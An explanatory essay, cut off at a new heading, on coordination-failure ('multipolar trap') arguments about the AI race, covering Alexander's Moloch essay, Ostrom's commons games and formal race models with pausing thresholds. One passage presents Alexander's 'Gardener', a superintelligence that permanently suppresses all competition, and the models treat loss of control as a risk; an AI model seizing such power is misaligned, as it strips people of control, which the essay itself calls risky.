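# Diagnostic and predictive readings of coordination-failure arguments about AI

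## What is a multipolar trap, and what are the two ways of reading it?

In a multipolar trap, several competing parties each act in their own interest and together reach a result they all like less than mutual restraint. Overfishing and arms races are the usual examples. Writers on artificial intelligence apply the idea to the companies and states that build the most capable systems. In their account, each might prefer that everyone went slower, but each goes fast because a rival may not slow down.

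Critics find this argument fatalistic, because saying that no competitor can quit the race sounds much like saying that nobody can stop it. Defenders reply that they are diagnosing the problem, and that anyone who wants to end the race must first understand what keeps it going. Whether that reply succeeds depends on what the argument claims, and its proponents do not all claim the same thing.

### A lake, two companies and two games

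One everyday case is a lake with a thousand fish farms. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) made it a standard example among people who worry about AI, and *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a critique on the blog Nintil, goes through the figures. Each farm earns $1,000 a month before pollution, and each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month. When all thousand pollute, no farm makes a profit. A filter costs $300 a month and stops one farm's waste, so if every owner runs one, each makes $700. But an owner who switches the filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 to the farm's own waste. That owner now makes $999 and the others $699. Switching off gains an owner $299 however many neighbours filter. Owners therefore switch off their filters one after another until no farm makes a profit, and an owner who then runs a filter alone loses $299 a month.

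Game theorists call that end state an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices where no party can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium isn't necessarily a good outcome, and a game can have more than one. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give the example of two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, even though one friend won't be at their favourite.

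The AI case looks much like the lake. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who runs its competitor Anthropic, spoke together in Davos. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society can get the transition right, but that this would take coordination. Amodei expected AI to be better than humans at everything within perhaps one or two years, and said he would have preferred Hassabis's timeline of five to ten. His reason for not slowing down was that geopolitical adversaries are building the same technology at a similar pace, and an enforceable agreement with them is very hard to get.

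Whether the two companies are in the same kind of trap as the fish farmers depends on what each would do if it knew its rival had stopped. A fish farmer would go on polluting even if the others stopped. That makes the lake a many-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting (here, polluting or racing) whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. In a trust game, also called a stag hunt, each side does best to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and to race if it doesn't. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, illustrate the trust game with the payoffs in the middle column below. Changing one number, the payoff for racing while the other side holds back, turns it into the prisoner's dilemma on the right.

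| What the two sides do | Trust game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 each | 10 each |
| One races, one holds back | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other | 12 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

In the right-hand column, racing is the better choice whatever the other player does, so mutual racing is the only equilibrium. In the middle column, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, and a player does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is more than one in nine. The numbers are only illustrative. Only their order matters, and that depends on how good it would be to win.

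Researchers disagree about which game an AI race resembles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who dispute the usual case for racing in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that it treats AI as a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think that a race to superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) is a trust game, or stag hunt, because the winner would face war, loss of control over the system and a dangerous concentration of power at home. Roussel and colleagues find conditions under which each description is right. The difference matters in practice because, according to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), a stag hunt is easier to solve, and every adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt.

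Hassabis and Amodei's remarks in Davos do not show which game they are in, because a player in either game would welcome an enforceable deal to slow down. Only a player in a trust game would also slow down without the threat of a penalty, given good evidence that the other side had done so.

### *Meditations on Moloch*

Alexander's essay appeared on the blog Slate Star Codex in July 2014, and much of the later argument uses its vocabulary. Moloch is an ancient god to whom worshippers sacrificed children. Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* uses the name for whatever fills the world with prisons and smokestacks that nobody seems to want. Alexander uses it for the pull of multipolar traps, because he thinks picturing the system as a person makes it clearer that no person is in charge.

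The essay's fourteen examples, which include fish farms, arms races, cancer and the United States Congress, all follow one principle. People competing for some good, X, get a chance to gain more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who take the chance outcompete those who refuse, until everybody has taken it. Their relative positions are then about the same as before, but all of them are worse off. The plainest example is an arms race, in which each country buys missiles because its neighbours do, and the missiles go unused.

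Alexander gives four reasons why multipolar traps have not already made life unbearable. First, resources are sometimes plentiful for a while, as when a dead whale sinks to the sea floor and feeds every creature that finds it. Second, physical limits sometimes restrain cruelty, because people who are starved and kept awake do little work. Third, competitors often have to please people. A coffee plantation has to sell to drinkers and attract pickers, so it cannot neglect either completely. Fourth, people can coordinate, above all through governments, but also through guilds, professions and the disapproval of their friends. Alexander reduces coordination to agreements plus some means of enforcing them, and considers it the only good reason of the four.

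Technology gradually removes the other three. Machines do not need sleep. Minds that can copy themselves could multiply until they had used up any surplus. Once robots do every job better and more cheaply, humans have no useful labour to sell and little money to spend, so firms lose their reason to please them. Technology may help coordination, because the internet makes it easier for people to organise. But coordination works only while the people coordinating hold most of the power, and a superintelligence would have more power than all of them combined.

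Alexander sees two likely endings. In one, a superintelligence pursues some arbitrary goal at the expense of everything else. In the other, copied and self-edited human minds compete until they have given up art, love and finally consciousness. The way out is what Alexander calls a Gardener, a single superintelligence that shares human values and is so far ahead of every rival that it can suppress competition permanently. This is risky advice for AI developers, because a company that trusts its own values more than its rivals' could take it as a reason to build a Gardener first.

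In some passages of the essay, Alexander diagnoses traps by identifying what holds them in place or keeps people out of them. He compares institutions to rivers, whose course depends on the terrain, and observes that people "can alter the incentive landscape" just as they dig canals. Students face constant pressure to cheat, but the school's rules and punishments limit cheating, or other students do so by shunning cheats. Near the end, he writes that Moloch's bargain (give up what you love most, and receive power) will be irresistible as long as it is on offer, and concludes that "we need to close the offer".

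Others are forecasts. Alexander predicts that as technology advances, "our coordination power will not be nearly up to the task". Another writer hopes to wall off one well-run society from the general competition, but Alexander replies "You die anyway!", because the competitors outside the wall will not stop.

The most quoted kind of sentence mixes diagnosis with prediction. Alexander writes that the river reaches the sea "absent an extraordinary effort to divert it", and he says of Moloch that "unless something changes it will be his victory and not ours". Both predictions are conditional, and readers easily overlook the condition. Elsewhere, Alexander has given odds of an AI disaster, but a reader can accept the mechanism he describes and reject those odds.

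### The charge of fatalism

The strongest form of the objection starts by assuming that the trap argument is right and no developer can stop alone without losing ground to the others. Help then has to come from an institution with authority over the developers. But institutions consist of people who compete for jobs, votes and status, and Alexander concedes that governments fall into traps of their own. The argument therefore applies to every remedy too, and anyone who accepts it has no way to act against the trap. This appears to lead to fatalism in the strict sense, the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does.

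The objection has a moral side too. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, notes in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that people use the race to justify both moving fast despite great harm to others and giving up on coordination because the other players supposedly won't change course. A description of incentives can quickly become an excuse when it presents a choice as a necessity. For example, on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Liv Boeree, who has done much to popularise the Moloch idea, describes countries that would all rather spend less on their armies, then says that because of the trap everyone "ends up having to do the crappy thing anyway".

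Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), traces the despair to a hidden premise of perfect competition. A perfectly competitive market has many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and complete information, so price falls to the cost of making one more unit and nobody has anything to spare. Any sacrifice that brings an advantage is compulsory in such a market, because whoever declines it goes out of business. Mowshowitz thinks people who despair picture the whole world as something close to this, at least over time, when the real world has slack. Mowshowitz reviews Alexander's examples and concedes defeat on Congress, but finds that most of the traps have not closed: poisons do not keep turning up in the coffee, repeated prisoner's dilemmas often end in cooperation, most countries' military budgets stay at a reasonable share of the economy, and scientists have organised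 against bad statistics.

Nintil presses the same point from the side of motive. Alexander seems to assume people who are 100 per cent selfish, and setting the figure at 95 would change a great deal. One of Alexander's thought experiments is a society in which everyone gives themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kills anyone who objects, purely because everyone expects everyone else to enforce the rule. On Nintil's telling it would fall apart over dinner. Somebody would tell the family that the rule was nonsense, the family would not kill a relative over it, and the news would spread from friend to friend. (Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, had long before criticised trap models for ignoring what people in traps do about them.)

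Mowshowitz's list is good evidence against the expectation that traps always close. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they close under certain conditions, because every item on the list has some cause, which a theory of traps should be able to explain. Mowshowitz closes by asking how all these lucky escapes come about, which is a diagnostic question.

Mowshowitz makes an exception to his optimism. He writes that saying "not today" to Moloch "won't cut it against an AGI or other super strong optimization process" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can). But the companies and states now racing to build such a system are made up of people with slack, reputations and second thoughts, and the competition among them is far from perfect. It therefore seems fair to apply the list to the race, but not to the system it might produce.

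### One sentence, two readings

Nearly everyone in this debate has said something like "each lab must race because the others will", where a lab is a company that develops AI.

On the diagnostic reading, a trap argument is an account of which conditions produce the bad result, and so which changes would prevent it. "Must" then means that racing is a lab's best move given what it expects its rivals to do, and "because the others will" is the condition that makes it the best move. If that expectation changes, or racing becomes bad enough for the lab, "must" no longer applies. On the predictive reading, the argument is a forecast that the bad result will happen, or probably will. Here "must" means "is bound to", and "the others will" is a prediction of what the rivals will do.

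In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab would race whatever its rivals did, so their racing would not be its reason. Someone who sincerely says that a lab races because its rivals do is describing a trust game, which has a second equilibrium in which no lab races.

Listeners to the Davos conversation split between these two readings. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, wrote that the executives had admitted to being in a prisoner's dilemma and that their message was "one of helplessness". But on the same stage Amodei had proposed a way around part of the problem. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining contest would be between Amodei and Hassabis, and Amodei was "very confident that we can work out" that one. Amodei also rejected the view that "we're doomed" and can do nothing. The remedy may be doubtful, but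 proposing it shows that Amodei was not predicting defeat.

Game theory by itself is closer to the diagnostic reading. Roussel and colleagues state that their framework identifies which outcomes are stable given the players' incentives and does not predict what the other player will do. The two readings are closest in the prisoner's dilemma, because it has a single equilibrium and rational players can be expected to reach it. That expectation holds only while the payoffs stay the same.

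Someone who holds the diagnostic reading has to defend three claims: that racing serves each lab under present conditions, that the labs would prefer mutual restraint, and that changing some named condition would change what they do. None of these claims includes a probability. Someone who holds the predictive reading can accept all three, but must also show that nobody will change the conditions in time, which requires evidence from politics and history. A forecaster can also predict a race without accepting the diagnosis, since the labs might race out of ambition or error. Grace imagines chess champions playing chess furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, so the incentives are not what makes them play it.

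Different evidence therefore counts against the two readings. A lasting slowdown would show that anyone who had called the race certain was wrong. A forecaster who had put it at 90 per cent could still be well calibrated after one such surprise, but probably not after a run of them. The slowdown would be consistent with the diagnosis if it came about through the kind of monitoring or penalties the diagnosis recommended. The diagnosis is wrong if those measures are introduced and work as designed but the labs race anyway. It is also wrong if winning turns out to be bad for the winner, so that racing was never in anyone's interest, or if the labs do not want restraint in the first place. Nintil makes this last point about sweatshops, arguing that an owner who does not care about the workers has no coordination problem, only preferences that other people dislike.

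A diagnostician can easily protect a diagnosis from all this by explaining every failure as the result of too weak a cure. That defense is no longer available if the diagnostician names the obstacle beforehand, as Grace asks in *An easy coordination problem?* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Hassabis and Amodei have all warned of grave danger from AI, and all have enormous means. Grace asks what precisely would stop them if they decided together that they wanted a mutual pause. Possible obstacles include getting the other necessary people to agree, working out the verification, and reaching the leader of China. "We could not tell whether the other side had stopped" would answer the question better than "It's a race" because it names a specific obstacle that others can check.

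## How does describing a trap show what would break it?

If the answer to Grace's question is "we could not tell whether the other side had stopped", the developers lack information that somebody could try to supply. The diagnostic defence generalises from cases like this. A trap argument derives a bad result from premises about the players' situation: nobody can enforce a contract between them, they cannot see what the others do, the payoffs are fixed, and they play only once. Anyone who wants a different result can ask what would make each premise false, and any change that would do so is a candidate lever.

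Readers of trap arguments have overlooked such premises for decades. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to everyone, where each herder gets the whole profit from an extra animal but bears only part of the damage from overgrazing, and so keeps adding animals. Hardin called this the tragedy of the commons and concluded that "ruin is the destination toward which all men rush". In the same sentence he limited this claim, which sounds like a forecast, to a society "that believes in the freedom of the commons". Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues (2002) observe in *The Drama of the Commons* that the logic of the tragedy seems inexorable but depends on a set of assumptions.

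The economist Mancur Olson wrote in 1965 that rational, self-interested people will not act in their common interest unless the group is quite small, or unless coercion or "some other special device" makes them. Ostrom (1990) remarks in *Reflections on the Commons* that many people who quote this sentence present Olson's book as more pessimistic than it is.

### The herder game

Ostrom, an American political economist, won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009. In *Reflections on the Commons*, the opening chapter of her book *Governing the Commons*, she models Hardin's pasture as a two-player game so that she can describe the usual remedies in the same terms as the problem.

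Two herders share a meadow that can feed a certain number of animals for a season. Each can either show restraint and graze half that number, or overgraze by putting out as many animals as will sell at a profit. If both show restraint, each earns 10, and if both overgraze, each earns 0. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. Overgrazing therefore earns a herder 1 more whatever the other does (11 instead of 10, or 0 instead of −1). This is a prisoner's dilemma, and two herders who cannot make a binding agreement will both overgraze and earn nothing.

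Suppose an authority fines anyone who overgrazes. Any penalty above 1 exceeds the gain from overgrazing and makes restraint the better choice, again whatever the other herder does. If the authority misses some offenders, the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it, must exceed 1. A fine of 4 would be enough even if the authority caught only one overgrazer in three, because the expected penalty would be about 1.33. In *Reflections on the Commons* the fine is 2, and Ostrom assumes at first that the authority catches every offender and never fines anyone else. Both herders then restrain themselves and earn 10.

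Real monitors also punish the innocent. Let the authority judge each herder correctly with probability p, so that it fines an overgrazer with probability p and a well-behaved herder with probability 1 − p. With a fine of 2, overgrazing costs 2p in expected fines and restraint costs 2(1 − p). Restraint is the better choice only if the difference between the two is more than the 1 that overgrazing gains:

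2p − 2(1 − p) > 1, which gives p > 0.75.

Ostrom works out what happens when the authority is right 70 per cent of the time. The table gives one herder's average earnings in each case.

| This herder / the other herder | No fine | Fine of 2, always correct | Fine of 2, correct 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains / restrains | 10 | 10 | 9.4 |
| Overgrazes / restrains | 11 | 9 | 9.6 |
| Restrains / overgrazes | −1 | −1 | −1.6 |
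| Overgrazes / overgrazes | 0 | −2 | −1.4 |

In the last column, overgrazing again yields more in both cases (9.6 against 9.4, and −1.4 against −1.6). Both herders therefore overgraze and each gets −1.4, which is worse than the result with no authority. So an intervention that would work at full strength can do harm when it is slightly weaker. Ostrom suspects that errors of this kind are more common than policy writers had assumed.

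A bigger fine can make up for a less accurate authority. For a fine of F to make the herders restrain themselves, the authority has to be right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/(2F), so a fine of 10 needs a little over 55 per cent. If the authority is right only half the time, no fine is big enough to change their behaviour. But herders who restrain themselves are still sometimes fined by mistake. With a fine of 10 and an authority that is right 60 per cent of the time, both herders restrain themselves and each loses an average of 4 a season to undeserved fines.

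### Playing more than once

Ostrom's herders choose only once. If they were to meet again, each could punish the other for cheating, without any authority, by refusing to cooperate from then on. This threat works better the sooner cheating is detected and the more the herders care about later seasons. Economists express how much they care as a discount factor, d, which is what a profit of 1 in the next round is worth now. The discount factor can also reflect doubt about whether there will be a next round. A herder who cares about the future as much as the present, but thinks each round has a 50 per cent chance of being the last, has a discount factor of 0.5.

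Suppose a cheat earns 11 a round for L rounds before the other herder finds out, after which both overgraze for good and earn 0. Steady restraint is worth 10/(1 − d) in total. Cheating is worth 11(1 − dᴸ)/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good when

dᴸ ≥ 1/11.

With a discount factor of 0.9, this holds as long as cheating is detected within 22 rounds. With a factor of 0.5, the limit is 3 rounds. Quick detection and patience can therefore substitute for each other.

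The limits are this high because a herder gains so little by defecting. If a lone defector earned 20 instead of 11, the right-hand side would rise from 1/11 to 1/2, and the limits would fall to 6 rounds and 1 round. An AI race in which the winner gets nearly everything would be closer to this second case, or more extreme. A developer that expects the race to be over in a year or two, as Amodei suggested in Davos, also expects few rounds in which a rival could retaliate.

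Repeating a prisoner's dilemma doesn't help the players cooperate if both know which round is the last. Nobody can punish cheating in that round, so both players cheat. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, credit this point to the mathematician John Nash. They add that when there is no last round, patient players can sustain cooperation but can just as easily get stuck in permanent defection, which is also an equilibrium. Having both equilibria makes the repeated prisoner's dilemma more like the trust game.

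Late information harms cooperation less than one might expect. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) extends the standard result about which outcomes patient players can sustain to games where players learn of each other's actions after a random delay and, in one version, sometimes never learn of them.

### A contract the herders write themselves

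Ostrom's last variation lets the herders make a binding agreement. Before the season starts, they negotiate how to share the meadow and the cost of hiring an enforcer, and nothing takes effect unless both agree. Each would veto an unequal split, so they share both equally. The deal is worth making as long as each herder's share of the cost is less than 10, because each is better off by 10 when both limit their grazing than when both overgraze.

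Under such a contract, a herder who thinks the terms rest on bad information can refuse them and, at worst, earn the same 0 as in the original trap. The herders fined by an unreliable authority could not refuse, and they ended up with −1.4. Ostrom also expects the contract to be cheaper to police. People who use the same meadow every year know how many animals it can feed, see what their neighbours are doing and have a reason to report them, whereas a government agency has to hire monitors and supervise them. The enforcer can also be private. Businesses often use private arbitrators, and professional sports leagues employ their own officials because players are always tempted to cheat.

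Ostrom calls the arrangement "no panacea". The herders may misjudge what the meadow can bear, their own monitoring may break down, and the enforcer may not act as promised. In game theory, a binding contract is by definition one that an outside party always enforces, so this variation assumes an enforcer that rival states, for example, may not have.

### Constraints that people take on faith

Ostrom found the trap models "extremely useful" for explaining how rational people can together produce a result that none of them wants. She objected to their use as metaphors in policy, where the constraints that an analyst holds fixed for the sake of the analysis "are taken on faith as being fixed in empirical settings", unless an outside authority changes them. Herders, fishers and villagers can often change their situation, unlike the two prisoners in the original story, who cannot because they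 are in jail and the district attorney sets the terms.

This habit of mind led people to opposite remedies, and each side thought its own was the only one. The political scientist William Ophuls wrote in 1973 of "the tragic necessity of Leviathan", meaning a government with strong powers of coercion. Robert J. Smith argued in 1981 that the only way out was to divide the commons into private property. Both started from the same tragedy, so the tragedy alone cannot have determined which remedy they chose. Both also believed that the change had to come from outside. Alexander's Gardener, the superintelligence that suppresses competition from above, is the same kind of solution.

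Ostrom's counterexample is the inshore fishery at Alanya, on the south coast of Turkey, which the ecologist Fikret Berkes had studied. About a hundred fishers worked there, many in boats with a crew of two or three. By the early 1970s they were fighting over the best spots, sometimes violently, and the competition had pushed up their costs. Members of the local cooperative began to experiment with ways to share the spots, and after more than ten years they had a system.

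Every September the fishers list all the usable spots, spaced so that one net does not block fish from the next, and draw lots for them. Each day, every boat moves one spot east. In January the fish start migrating the other way, and the boats start moving one spot west each day. When there are more boats than spots, fishers who draw blanks mend nets or fish with longlines until their turn, according to the SES Library's case record *Alanya Coastal Fishery*.

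The rota removes most of the need for monitoring. A fisher whose turn it is at a good spot will be there early in the morning, so anyone who tries to take the spot will run into its rightful user. The other fishers side with the rightful user because they want the same protection on their own good days. The few offences were settled in the local coffeehouse. Ostrom doubts that government officials could have designed such a system without posting staff to fish full time in Alanya.

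Kaivanto (2018), in *Community-level natural resource management institutions*, uses game theory to explain why lotteries like this one last. In one example, a good spot yields 14 and a poor one 6. Two fishers who both go to the good spot get 7 each. Since 7 is more than 6, both go there, and together they earn 14 instead of the 20 they could have earned by using both spots. Taking turns would give each an average of 10, but the fisher at the poor spot would still be tempted to join the other. If the rightful user drives off any intruder he notices, so that the intruder earns nothing that day, then with these figures noticing one intrusion in seven is enough to remove the temptation. At Alanya the fishers noticed practically all intrusions, at no cost, because the spots were small and someone worked each of them every day. Under the rota, a boat that stayed on a good spot also wronged a different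 neighbour each morning. Kaivanto points out that large offshore grounds are much more expensive to watch.

The fishers managed this with very little formal power. According to SES Library, their agreement was not legally binding. The cooperative had neither the legal authority nor the money to bring every fisher under its control. The mayor and the local police received a copy of the agreement, and national law gave cooperatives some say over "local arrangements", but the fishers enforced the agreement themselves. The system could not protect them from decades of tourist development, which Kaivanto writes had completely displaced fishing at Alanya by 2005.

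The Alanya fishery disproves the claim that people in a commons dilemma can never get out by themselves, but it is weaker evidence that any particular group can. The rota enforced itself because a boat in the wrong place is easy to see. Nobody has yet established that a large AI training run that broke an agreement would also be easy to detect.

### Where the step from premise to lever can fail

Making a premise false removes the reason for expecting the trap, but the trap may still be there. One premise, for example, is that the players cannot see each other. If the two herders play once, with no fines, and can watch each other all season, each still gains 1 by overgrazing. Monitoring helps them only if there is also a penalty or future rounds in which they can retaliate. Monitoring could be enough by itself only in a trust game. Someone who proposes ending the AI race through monitoring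 therefore has to say either which game the developers are playing or what will happen to a developer caught cheating.

Mistaking a prisoner's dilemma for a trust game is worse than the reverse. Developers in a prisoner's dilemma will keep racing if all they get is better information about each other. Treating a trust game as a prisoner's dilemma mainly wastes effort, since the stronger remedy works there too.

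A list of levers drawn from a model's premises can also be incomplete. Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, describes laboratory experiments in which isolated, anonymous players took too much from a shared resource. When the experimenters let the players talk, they took less and earned more. Under the standard theory, talking should have made no difference because the players' promises weren't binding. The model had left out something about people, so its premises didn't reveal that communication was a lever.

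Identifying what would break a trap doesn't show that anyone can put it into practice. A model can include a perfect monitor without showing where to find one or what it would cost, and Ostrom notes that the herder game leaves out the cost of creating and running the central authority. EGAP's *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts* summarises research in six countries, where monitoring by local people significantly reduced the use of shared resources. This is about as direct a test of a remedy as the subject offers. But in a groundwater experiment in Ceará, Brazil, few of the 80 communities that were offered monitoring took it up, despite careful preparation. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* reports that communities were less likely to adopt monitoring, itself a tool for acting together, where they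 or their leaders found it harder to coordinate. Paul Ferraro, one of the researchers in the six-country project, warned in Newswise's *Community involvement in natural resource management leads to less overexploitation* that policymakers spend much of their money and effort on measures with no practical effect.

A wrong diagnosis can destroy a solution that already works. In Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India, governments nationalised village forests on the theory that villagers could not manage them. In many places the villagers had been limiting their own harvests for generations. The new national agencies issued elaborate rules but could not employ enough foresters to enforce them, and paid the ones they had so little that many lived partly on bribes. Without effective limits, forests that had been under local control became open to anyone. Ostrom explains the mistake in terms of her games: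 outside analysts often assume that there is no enforcement when the enforcer is not a government, so they mistake a group that already has a contract for one still in the original trap.

In later work, *A diagnostic approach for going beyond panaceas*, Ostrom (2007) argues against the presumption that scholars can build simple predictive models of how people use natural resources and deduce universal solutions from them. She asked why some groups escape a trap and others do not, and *Reflections on the Commons* suggests several possible reasons some stay trapped. The members may be unable to talk to each other, have no way to build trust, or feel that they share no future. Powerful members who profit from the situation may block any change. Outside authorities may prevent the group from making its own rules, or events may move too fast for the group to adapt.

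This list is more useful than the bare model for judging the AI race, and it gives mixed results. The heads of the leading companies can talk to each other, as they did in Davos. But the fishers of Alanya took more than ten years to get their rota right, and on Amodei's timeline AI developers do not have that long.

How far Ostrom's evidence applies to AI is uncertain. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies her ideas to it, treating AI as a problem of governance design instead of a tragedy that only enclosure or regulation from above can avert. But Ostrom studied only renewable resources within a single country, each with 50 to 15,000 users who depended heavily on it. She also excluded cases where users could do major harm to outsiders. That exclusion matters for AI because herders who agree to stop overgrazing have solved the whole problem, while AI developers could reach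 an agreement that suits all of them but leaves everyone else with more risk than they would accept.

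## What do models of the AI race say about when it can be stopped?

Models of the AI race include in their payoffs the possibility that racing ends in a disaster that hits every player, including the winner. By comparison, overgrazing can wipe out the profits of Ostrom's herders but will not kill them all.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. In the model, disaster is more likely when the teams are more hostile to each other, when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities and, usually, when there are more of them. With two teams at maximum hostility, and skill and risk-taking equally important to winning, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if neither team knows anyone's capabilities and 67 per cent if both know everyone's.

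### Two firms that can change speed

Those teams choose their precautions once, so none of them can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment. Writing after Amodei called for "pacing the frontier" in September 2026, they ask when profit-seeking firms would do that without a government making them.

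Each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. Safety, meaning the level of capability that researchers and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed speed g, which is also between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the safe level. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, λ, is roughly the chance of a disaster per year. It can increase with the distance above the safe level, but it is constant in the simplest version of the model.

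A firm's profit rises at rate α from its own progress and falls at a smaller rate β from its rival's. When both race, each firm's profit therefore grows at α − β. The firms care only about their own future profits, discounted at rate r. Any concern for the public would make restraint easier.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and exactly at the safe level. If both pace, which here means advancing only as fast as safety does, their profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no risk. Measured in years of current profit, the future is then worth

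1/(r − g(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow faster, but the hazard acts like an extra discount rate, because next year's profit arrives only if no disaster comes first:

1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The left side is the danger that pacing avoids, and the right side is the profit growth that it gives up.

Fudenberg and Koh do not specify the unit of time. If one unit is ten years, one of their examples has α = 0.2, β = 0.1, r = 0.3 and g = 0.5 in yearly terms. The right side is then 0.05, so both firms are better off pacing once the hazard exceeds about 5 per cent a year. At a hazard of 9 per cent a year, joint pacing is worth 4.00 years of current profit to each firm, and joint racing is worth 3.45.

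That comparison shows which outcome the firms would prefer if they could choose together. But each firm controls only its own speed, so they may not reach that outcome. Fudenberg and Koh use two cutoffs to determine whether they can.

The lower cutoff also happens to be 5 per cent. Below it, a firm that abandons joint pacing to race alone will do at least as well as under joint racing, whatever its rival does, so pacing cannot last. At or above 5 per cent, pacing can last because each firm expects the other to start racing if it races first.

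The upper cutoff comes from the choice facing a firm at the safe level that is slightly ahead of a rival that will race regardless. By pacing for a while, the leader escapes the hazard but gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. This is more than (1 − g)(α − β) because the rival's progress keeps reducing the leader's profit. In the example, the cutoff is 10 per cent a year. Above that hazard, the leader does better by slowing down even if its rival never does, so racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium. Between 5 and 10 per cent, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in a trust game, and the result depends on what the firms expect of each other.

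The choice between racing and pacing can be close. For a leader with a one-year head start and a hazard of 9 per cent, racing on is worth 3.45 years of profit. If the leader paces instead, the rival needs two years to catch up, and pacing is worth 3.40 years of profit if the rival then keeps racing, or 3.70 if the rival then paces too.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If safety advanced at 80 per cent of racing speed instead of 50 per cent, they would fall to 2 and 4 per cent a year. A higher β, which means each firm gains more at the other's expense, also lowers the first cutoff, because two such firms gain little by racing together. The hostile teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model behave differently because only one of them can win.

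The firms may also pause too late. Capabilities already above the safe level stay dangerous during a pause, so a firm that pauses gives up growth and still bears the risk until safety catches up. With a hazard of 9 per cent, two tied firms in the example will pause until safety catches up only if that takes less than about 15 months.

Hidden progress also makes pacing harder. In one version of the model, a firm sees its rival's systems only when the rival deploys them, so a firm that cheats can build a lead before the other reacts. In the example, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a longest tolerable delay of about six years if the hazard is 9 per cent a year, but less than 11 months if it is 6 per cent. Firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal work.

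### Two states that choose once

In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state either races to superintelligence or pauses. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the system, while a pausing state that wins has no such risk. The 15 per cent is an estimate informed by surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 researchers put the chance of a disaster of this size at 10 per cent or more.

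Four other quantities determine what the states do. The capability gap is the stronger state's lead. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 (losing the race is as good as winning it) to 1 (the winner takes everything). The harm from lost control, C, falls on both states. Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much a lead or a shortcut on safety improves a state's chances of winning. A safe win is worth 1 to a state, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C.

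Take two equally capable states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning to 82 per cent, and its expected payoff is

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), or about 0.695 − 0.123C.

This is less than 0.5 once C exceeds 1.59. Since defeat is worth 0 here, a state stops cheating on a mutual pause when it considers catastrophe worse than defeat by more than 1.59 times the gap between defeat and victory.

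A state needs a stronger fear to pause while its rival races. The expected value of pausing alone is 0.182 − 0.123C, and that of joining the race is 0.425 − 0.15C. Pausing is better only if C exceeds 8.86.

These thresholds separate three of the "worlds" that Roussel and colleagues describe. When C is below 1.59, both states race (Preemption). Between 1.59 and 8.86, each does what it expects the other to do (Trust). Above 8.86, both pause (Safe Harmony). The fourth world, Subversion, requires unequal states. If the stronger state would win 88 per cent of the time when both behave alike, then once C passes 1.35 it pauses whatever its rival does, but the weaker state keeps racing until C reaches 3.56.

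The appendix formulas also show how much the thresholds move for equal states.

| Conditions | Racing is the only equilibrium if C is below | Pausing is best whatever the rival does if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| More uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.76 | 2.16 |

Uncertainty helps because skipping precautions gives a state less of an advantage when nobody knows what it takes to succeed. In the third row, skipping them raises a state's chance of beating an equal but pausing rival to only 68 per cent.

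The model favors a pause in one respect, because it assumes that when both states pause, one of them still wins safely and collects the full prize. A state would need a greater fear of catastrophe to accept a moratorium that delayed the benefits of superintelligence for decades or gave them up.

### When the catastrophe drops out

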